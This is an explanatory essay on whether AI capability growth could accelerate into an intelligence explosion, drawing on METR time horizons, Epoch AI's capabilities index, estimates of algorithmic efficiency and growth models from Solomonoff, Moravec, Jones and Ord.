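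High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but the processors themselves did not. High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked in layers, and advanced packaging joins it to the processor.

Electricity is another problem. By January 2026, the power capacity of the world's AI hardware was comparable to New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the power capacity of the largest single site doubling every ten months since mid-2024, although a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The companies paying for this growth are also running short of capital. Investment takes up most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits and was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need to borrow, draw on savings or slow their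 investment.

None of this proves that growth is about to stop. Manufacturers can build more memory factories, and high prices give them a reason to. Growth in the computing capacity sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds no statistically significant evidence of a further slowdown, and a lull between chip generations could explain the signs of one.

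### Does the chain of S-curves have a ceiling?

Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued in 2012 that every natural process that seems to grow exponentially turns out to follow an S-curve. On a logistic curve, a quantity x approaches a ceiling K and grows at the rate

r × (1 − x/K)

where r is its early growth rate. At 1 percent of the ceiling it grows at 99 percent of its early rate and looks exponential. At 10 percent it grows at 90 percent of that rate, and the bend starts to show. Modis concludes that once the curve visibly departs from an exponential, only about one more factor of ten remains.

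It is hard to tell whether growth in price-performance has begun to slow toward a ceiling. Epoch AI's interval for that growth runs from 36 to 66 percent a year. This range is consistent with growth that has no ceiling, but also with growth that began at 60 percent and has slowed to 48 percent because price-performance has reached a fifth of its ceiling.

Modis also pointed to trends that he thought had already slowed. Some of these examples now look wrong. He wrote that the number of internet users had stopped growing for the time being, but billions of people have come online since. His argument about historical milestones was stronger. He calculated that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, which plainly didn't happen. This is evidence against the countdown charts, but it has little bearing on the price of computing.

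In a reply printed with the essay, Kurzweil objected that he had made the same point about S-curves himself, and that successive computing technologies had together kept up the exponential trend. He dismissed car accidents, AIDS cases and GDP as irrelevant because they aren't information technologies. Recent history gives him some support. Heat stopped processor clock speeds from rising much after the mid-2000s, but designers kept improving performance by running thousands of simple calculations at the same time.

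Modis had anticipated the chain of S-curves, though. He argued that the small curves lie inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, which is a weak answer because past shifts from one curve to the next don't guarantee another. His better reply was that physics allows a further improvement of "trillions fold".

Several decades of price-performance data could distinguish between the two views. If Modis is right, doublings should take longer with each new technology, or each technology should supply fewer of them. If Kurzweil is right, the doubling time should shrink from one technology to the next and fall below a year fairly soon. A doubling time that stayed near 1.7 years would fit neither view, since it would show neither a ceiling nor an acceleration.

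Kurzweil expects three-dimensional circuits to be the next technology to take over. Manufacturers already stack memory, and stacked memory was one of the parts in short supply in 2025, but most processors are still essentially flat. If companies can stack processors in many layers and sell them at a lower cost per calculation, that would be good evidence for his view that new technologies keep the doubling going as old ones reach their limits.

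### How many doublings does physics allow?

The best-known physical limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit calculations per second on 700 watts, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules each. That is about 120 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, which would leave 27 doublings of energy efficiency if each calculation erased only one bit. Fewer remain, because an eight-bit multiplication passes through many logic gates that discard information. If each calculation erases 100 bits, about 20 doublings remain. At one doubling every 1.7 years, they would last until about 2060.

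Energy isn't yet the main cost of computing. An H100 chip running continuously for five years uses about $2,500 of electricity at eight cents a kilowatt-hour, a tenth of its 2025 price. Chips can therefore become several times cheaper before electricity becomes the larger cost. After that, computing can get much cheaper only if energy gets cheaper or each calculation uses less of it.

This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's 2045 prediction. Even if each calculation erased a single bit, his $1,000 machine with 10²⁶ calculations per second would give off at least 290 kilowatts of heat, about as much power as 290 American homes use. One year's production of a billion such machines would need about 290 terawatts, roughly fifteen times the power humanity now uses from all sources.

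Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy, but such computers are still experimental and save the most energy when they run slowly. On Earth, cooling the chips doesn't help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the colder chips save. A trillionfold improvement would take forty doublings, about twice the number left for ordinary chips on the 100-bit assumption. Kurzweil's estimate of how much computing can still improve therefore depends on reversible computing or extremely cheap energy.

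Heat also limits three-dimensional circuits long before Landauer's bound matters. An H100 already gives off about 90 watts per square centimetre, roughly ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate. Two layers of processors produce twice the heat over the same area, and the lower layer's heat has to escape through the upper one. Memory produces much less heat than processors, which is one reason manufacturers have stacked it first.

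### Moore's law in other fields

Kurzweil's singularity also needs rapid progress in medicine and in connecting brains to computers. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt Technical University, objects to applying computing's growth curve to such fields. He argues that Moore's law held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. Other fields have no such plan, and their problems may be of a different kind.

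Nordmann's main example is the brain–computer interface. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought alone, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. That is a doubling every eleven months, and enthusiasts expected such interfaces to match the speed of speech by 2020. He replied that the limit was the concentration needed to send each bit. Removing that need would require a much better understanding of how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain, which faster electronics wouldn't provide.

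Nordmann made a similar point about the "lab on a chip", which takes many measurements from one drop of blood. Visionaries expected a second Moore's law to transform diagnosis, but he thought doctors already had more data than they could use.

Developments in genetics since then bear on both sides of this argument. Kurzweil reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005, halving roughly every fifteen months. So there was a second Moore's law, in genetics, and it was slightly faster than the one for computing. But doctors still can't use most people's genomes to predict which common diseases they will get.

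## Do doublings of computing power become doublings of capability?

Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily produce more capable machines by itself, just as cheaper genome sequencing doesn't guarantee results. To find out whether it has, researchers need a measure of capability, and test scores work only for a short time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right, so a score of 60 percent can never double. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that AI systems master new benchmarks too quickly to allow a long trend line. By 2018 language models outscored humans on a reading comprehension benchmark, although they were still useless for most tasks. Once models master a test, researchers write a harder one, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

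Two measures avoid this problem by putting tasks of very different difficulty on one scale. The research organisation METR rates tasks by how long they take people, while Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index.

### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measured ability by task length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

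For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR combined three sets of tasks from software and AI research. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 16 hours. METR timed people with relevant expertise and, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, ran each model about eight times on each task. It then fitted a curve for each model that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

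chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve gives 80 percent.

A model with a 16-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily be trusted with two days' work. If b is 1, it fails half of 16-hour tasks, a fifth of four-hour tasks and one in a hundred ten-minute tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and the model may finish them much sooner.

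| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January update (2026), which introduced a revised set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the lower bound for Mythos Preview comes from METR.

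METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the doubling time in 2024 may have been four months, and the January 2026 update gave 89 days for the period since 2024. These estimates differ partly because they have different starting points. The horizon took about five months to double between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, but less than four between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. Growth may have switched once to a faster exponential, or the doubling time may keep shrinking, but there are too few models to tell which.

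METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable, because Time Horizon 1.1 has no tasks longer than that to test them on. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite contains few very long tasks and that the times humans need for them are more often guessed than measured. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling. So METR's suite has saturated, much as the older benchmarks did.

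In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities still improve exponentially, but the models are weaker at judgement than at coding.

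### How solid are the doublings?

The human times are uncertain even for shorter tasks. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out everyone who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error that affects all tasks alike moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. The slope would be wrong if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

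Some doublings may also be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

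GPT-4 started near the bottom of this flat stretch, and the best models had left it by early 2025. Some of the apparent speed-up around 2024 may therefore come from the tasks. The flat stretch can't explain the rise from one hour to more than five during 2025, because that rise happened entirely above it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rates AI models by their benchmark results, without relying on human timings. Many models have results on several benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses this overlap to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. On the index's arbitrary scale, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167.

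Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra it rose at about 16 points a year, so the index shows one clear acceleration around 2024 and little sign of another. Progress within Anthropic may have accelerated more recently. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on Anthropic's version of the index. METR warned that this version covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

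In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings a year, or one every four months, which agrees fairly well with METR's recent figures. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line on Epoch AI's scale and an exponential curve on METR's.

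### What more computation buys

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's work to relate the index to training computation. The index rises almost in a straight line when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of computation adds about 4.5 points, and each tenfold increase adds about 15, whatever the starting point.

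Each equal gain therefore requires multiplying computation by the same factor. The 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would take about 40 times as much computation if nothing else improved. The next 24 points would take another 40-fold increase, to about 1,600 times the original amount. However, each doubling of computation adds about 4.5 points, which is nearly one doubling of the 80% time horizon by Naam's rule, so doubling computation roughly doubles capability on METR's scale.

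More training computation also produces larger models that solve problems smaller ones fail, whereas the dog's mind in Vinge's thought experiment only runs faster. But the improvement in chips that Kurzweil's argument relies on accounts for only a small part of the progress. With price-performance doubling every 1.7 years, a fixed training budget would gain less than three points a year. Training computation has actually grown fivefold a year, mostly through higher spending, and that growth is worth about ten points a year.

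### Better methods

The rest comes from algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency triples in a year, a company can match last year's model with a third of the computation, or use the same computation to train a model that would have needed three times as much a year earlier. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates from work led by Anson Ho, Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, and add a simple calculation of their own for GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

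| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly improvement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All stages of development | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Ho, 2026 | All stages of development | 10 times | 3.6 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining at small scale | 1.5 times | 21 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 9 months |
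| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2's pretraining, 2019–2026 | about 2.5 times | 9 months |

The estimates differ partly because some cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Others also count improvements in the later training that turns this model into a useful assistant or agent. The data are also poor, since outsiders have only uncertain estimates of the computation used to train models released after 2024.

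Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from building bigger models. If a new method saves little computation in a small model but a lot in a large one, its benefit depends on how much computation a company already uses. This apparent progress would then slow down if spending on computation levelled off.

The index provides a rough check on these numbers. A gain of 15 points a year corresponds to about a tenfold increase in the product of computation and efficiency. Training computation accounts for a factor of five, which leaves a factor of about two for better methods. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the index should have risen by about 25 points a year. The estimates near two or three are therefore easier to reconcile with the index. This doesn't rule out the high estimate, because the figures come from different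 periods and the most capable model doesn't always have the largest training run.

### The choice of scale

Walsh's point that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale also applies to real measures of capability. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, are logarithms of the more basic odds of winning. An extra 120 points roughly doubles a player's odds against a fixed opponent. If a program gains 120 points every year, its rating therefore rises linearly while its odds grow exponentially.

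The same choice arises with the ECI. For their calculations, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e (about 2.7) raised to the power of the index. Doubling training computation adds 4.5 points to the index, which makes a model 90 times as capable by their definition, although the choice of scale doesn't change what the model can do.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If he is right, claims that AI progress is exponential or slowing down are really claims about particular tests.

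Ord also shows that a measure can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A time horizon is somewhat like the mean time between failures in engineering. Suppose a task consists of many equal steps, and a model has the same chance of completing each one. The table shows how many steps the task can have before the model's chance of finishing it falls to 50%.

| Success rate on each step | Steps at 50% success |
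|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 100% | no limit |

Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the horizon ten times as long. If the error rate fell linearly to zero, the horizon would follow a curve like Walsh's 1/(1−t) and reach a finite-time singularity, but this would only mean that the model had stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. Ord notes that such a model could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Another system might solve much harder problems with far less computing power.

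### Does the trend measure general intelligence?

METR's critics have long doubted that the time a task takes a human is a good measure of its difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised METR's careful choice of tasks but thought the graph rested on a "flawed premise". METR replies that human time strongly predicts which tasks a model will complete. Fithian's analysis supports METR for most task lengths, but not for those between 2 and 30 minutes.

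Marcus also ridiculed a forecast that AI would do a reasonable job on most messy hour-long tasks within a year. That dismissal now looks too confident. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that the company's agents complete 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. These are OpenAI's own estimates and cover only AI research.

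The objection about realism has held up better. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR's original tasks can all be scored automatically, which leaves little room for judgement. None involve working with or against other agents, and very few punish a mistake. Ordinary work often has all of these difficulties.

Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The 80% horizons inferred from the ECI are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap may come from the human timings, because a specialist can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. Even a tenfold correction would still leave a factor of three or four.

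He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Yet success on the longer tasks at least doubled between March and October. Agents can apparently get much better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones, so a user who needs reliable work will see less progress than one who can check the result and try again.

Capabilities are also very uneven. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. In METR's November update, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks have no simple automatic check. Ord suspects that current systems might not master such work even with unlimited computing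 power, because much of their recent progress comes from training on problems with checkable answers.

Another gap in the evidence is that neither METR's horizon nor the ECI directly measures how well a system learns from few examples. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, a company that gets a higher score by using ten times the computation hasn't made its system more intelligent. Better algorithmic efficiency would count, at least if the system also needed less data.

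The two trends are good evidence that AI systems can do more and longer tasks whose results are easy to check, but much weaker evidence that a single quantity called general intelligence is doubling. An intelligence explosion might not require such a doubling, though. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Finding better algorithms is partly a checkable task, so AI systems could speed up AI research even while they remained poor at much other work.

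## When would a feedback loop turn steady doublings into runaway growth?

AI systems that help design their successors create a feedback loop. Each improvement speeds up research, but the next one is usually harder to find. Growth accelerates only if the speedup outweighs the added difficulty, and several researchers have tried to work out when it would.

### Researchers that run on the chips they improve

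Suppose AI programs do all the research that makes computer chips faster, and chip speed first doubles in two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so they finish the same amount of research in one year and chip speed doubles again. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and the total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

This example gives a cause for the sequence of halved doubling times that leads to a finite-time singularity. Ord uses the example to explain an idea from the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

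Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also took account of what the machines cost. In his model, c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on artificial researchers:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = kc

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as the money can buy machines. In the second, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose the constant k so that the human community alone, with a size of 1, would double computing power per dollar every four years. A community twice that size would double it every two years.

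For any positive level of spending, c goes to infinity at a definite date. If one year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, that date is 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that budget it is 11 years away, and with a hundredth it is 21.5 years away. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the feedback loop produces most of the growth once it gets going.

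Solomonoff thought the equations would break down before growth became infinite, but that the scientific community's capacity could still grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years. He also saw that the model relied on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies such as transistors. The model's main weakness is the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Ord points out that Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital to keep going.

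In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) investigated how strong the feedback has to be. He first assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, which produced a singularity. He then weakened the assumption, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. If computing power is only proportional to knowledge, as in Kurzweil's model, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, because computers become both faster and more numerous, the model again produces a singularity.

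Four years later he found the threshold between the two. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation

dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n)

for a quantity x that starts at 1. The solution, x = (n/(n − t))^n, goes to infinity at t = n. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at t = 1, an exponent of 1.1 at t = 10 and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. Any exponent above 1 is enough, though a smaller one means a longer wait. With an exponent of 1.1, each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the last, and with 1.01 it takes 99.3 percent as long.

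The programmer Hal Finney had worked out similar equations, but he doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), he expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating so many computers and people. Another participant replied that people doing such exercises were trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Economists already had an equation that included both effects.

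### Jones's research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. In work on AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency.

The two exponents are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input. If λ is 0.6, one percent more researchers produce about 0.6 percent more progress. Doubling the number of researchers produces only 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

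The exponent 1−β describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If β were zero, doubling the technology level would double yearly progress, so a fixed number of researchers could sustain a constant percentage growth rate. In most fields β is positive because ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling the technology level raises yearly progress only 1.41-fold, so the same researchers need 41 percent longer for the next doubling.

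Steady doubling therefore requires a growing research effort. The gain from extra researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty when

λ/β = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research effort

This ratio is the returns to research. It is 2 if a technology doubles every year while the effort devoted to it doubles every two years. Economists can estimate it from the two growth rates without knowing λ and β separately.

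### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose AI systems can do the research as well as people can. A company that makes its AI twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips, so the research labour is

L = C × A

where C is the computing power available to run them. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With the number of chips fixed, growth accelerates if the exponent of A is greater than 1, which happens when λ/β is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a condition like this to answer Good, arguing that even a machine that can do all of the design work won't cause an explosion if the returns to research are too low.

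Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. Every later doubling then takes 93.3 percent as long as the last, and together they take

6 ÷ (1 − 0.933) ≈ 90 months

so efficiency reaches a finite-time singularity after about 7.5 years. If β is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last.

| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | λ/β = 1.2 | λ/β = 1 | λ/β = 0.75 |
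|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about a thousandfold | 3.7 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 20 | about a millionfold | 5.6 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| 30 | about a billionfold | 6.5 years | 15 years | 210 years |
| infinitely many | no limit | 7.5 years | never | never |

These very different futures look similar at first. The second doubling takes 5.6 months in the fastest case and 6.9 months in the slowest, and the estimates of algorithmic efficiency are far too rough to detect that difference.

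Returns below 1 could still allow a great deal of progress. If automation suddenly multiplied the research labour by 100, a λ of 0.6 would make progress about sixteen times as fast. With β at 0.8 that advantage would fade, but growth would take 20 doublings to slow to its original pace. Those doublings would take a little over three years, compared with ten years at a steady six months each. This assumes that artificial researchers have enough of everything else they need, such as chips for experiments.

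The model also leaves out intelligence. A larger A means more researchers of the same quality, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably not achieve much. Solomonoff, however, thought that multiplying a machine's capacity would multiply its scientific output by even more, since the parts of one machine can share what they know far better than human colleagues can. In Jones's terms, λ could be greater than 1 for machines, which would make an estimate based on human laboratories too low.

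### Are the returns above 1?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case that returns to AI software research exceed 1. In the measurements they collected, the computation needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models it halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 14 months), while the cost of running them halved every 3.6 months. From the language-model figures, Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency in both training and use doubled about every six months. They compared this with the growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown.

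Other kinds of software improved much less. Eth and Davidson cite a wider survey in which nearly half of algorithm families barely improved over several decades on problems with very large datasets. If a different kind of AI replaced language models, its algorithms might not improve as quickly.

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed methods for estimating the productivity of research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both this work and Eth and Davidson's imply that software progress wouldn't accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers. An explosion would therefore have to come from the extra labour that better AI supplies.

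Ho and Whitfill later estimated λ/β for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the plausible values ranged from below 1 to above 1. Papers are also a poor measure of effort because ideas move between fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a type of connection inspired by computer vision.

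Their second method used data from OpenAI since late 2022. Its computing power had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave computing about two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and assumed that algorithmic efficiency had tripled each year. In continuously compounded rates, this gives

λ/β = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

which is just below the threshold. But the result depends heavily on the efficiency figure, for which published estimates run from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table repeats the calculation across that range. Its last column applies a correction for a fixed supply of chips.

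| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β | Effective returns with a fixed supply of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 times | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 3 times | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 0.67 |

These numbers don't show whether the returns are above or below 1. They could also all be too low, because they leave out the academic research OpenAI benefits from, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's own research. Counting it would lower the measured growth in effort and so raise the estimated returns.

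### When the chips run short

The correction matters because AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, not just ideas. If computing has two-thirds of the weight in research and labour has one-third, doubling labour alone multiplies total research effort by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The returns that govern the feedback loop are then a third of λ/β, so even the table's most optimistic estimate falls below 1.

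A fixed supply of chips could be an even tighter limit than this. If every useful discovery needed a certain amount of experimental computing, adding artificial researchers would only lengthen the wait for chips, and growth would not run away whatever the value of λ/β. If researchers could replace large experiments with careful thought or tests that need less computing, extra labour would make up for the shortage of chips.

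Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether labour could substitute for computing, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. It could in their basic model, but not in a second model that allowed for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems.

Eth and Davidson respond to the worry about chips by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, the full λ/β would apply again. This reply works well for experiments on small models, but it fails if researchers have to test their ideas on models that use as much computing power as the largest ones, because the same chips can never run more than a few of those at a time. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the question with experiments,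 such as giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much they discover.

Companies would probably keep buying chips anyway. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, and companies spend it on computing and data that improve the AI further. This could relieve the shortage, though they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop.

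The returns could also change along the way. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with processes whose results are easy to check, so a few quick doublings wouldn't prove that more will follow.

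*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a simulation to model these uncertainties. It assumes that full automation would at first make AI progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a 60 percent chance that progress would then accelerate further. The simulation gives a 57 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and an 18 percent chance that at least ten years would. These percentages are somewhat less precise than they look, because they depend on the guesses that went into the model.

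### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equations above that raise A to a power, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that other equations don't have this property. One example is

dA/dt = k × A × ln A

The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to the logarithm of A, which rises by the same amount with every doubling. The nth doubling therefore takes about 1/n as long as the first. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long, so A never becomes infinite.

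Moravec had found this kind of growth in 2003 with almost the same formula. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred it to a true singularity because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Such growth could occur if A were the number of artificial researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the population grew. Ord admits that this is a narrow case, which duplicated work or harder problems could easily rule out.

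Ord's second argument covers many more cases. Jones's equation is continuous, so every tiny improvement immediately helps with the next one. But a company has to design, train and test a new model before the model can do any research. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps, one about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone.

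Ord calls the time needed to go once around such a loop the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is also finite, however large the improvements become.

The doubling time can shrink towards zero even if the generation time stays constant. Suppose each generation takes a month and squares a measure of ability that starts at 10. After a year the measure is 1 followed by 4,096 zeros. It doubles about 6,800 times during the twelfth month, or once every six minutes on average, but there is no singularity. Someone looking only at doubling times could easily think a singularity was close.

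Ord proves that a loop of this kind reaches a singularity only if it meets two conditions. The cycles have to shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. They do if each cycle takes half as long as the last, but not if the nth takes 1/n years. The improvements also have to add up to more than any fixed limit. Adding 1 in every cycle is enough to meet this condition, so the improvements needn't grow. Walsh's self-improving machine would fail it because its improvements halve each time.

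In theory, Solomonoff's loop passes both tests, because faster researchers would design each generation of chips in less time than the last. But a factory would still need time to make the chips, however quickly the researchers designed them.

### What a one-month floor would do

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI system can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it capable, and the gains would probably run out if the model itself stayed the same. Eth and Davidson also treat training time as a serious obstacle. They hope more efficient training would keep shortening it but don't claim this could go on forever.

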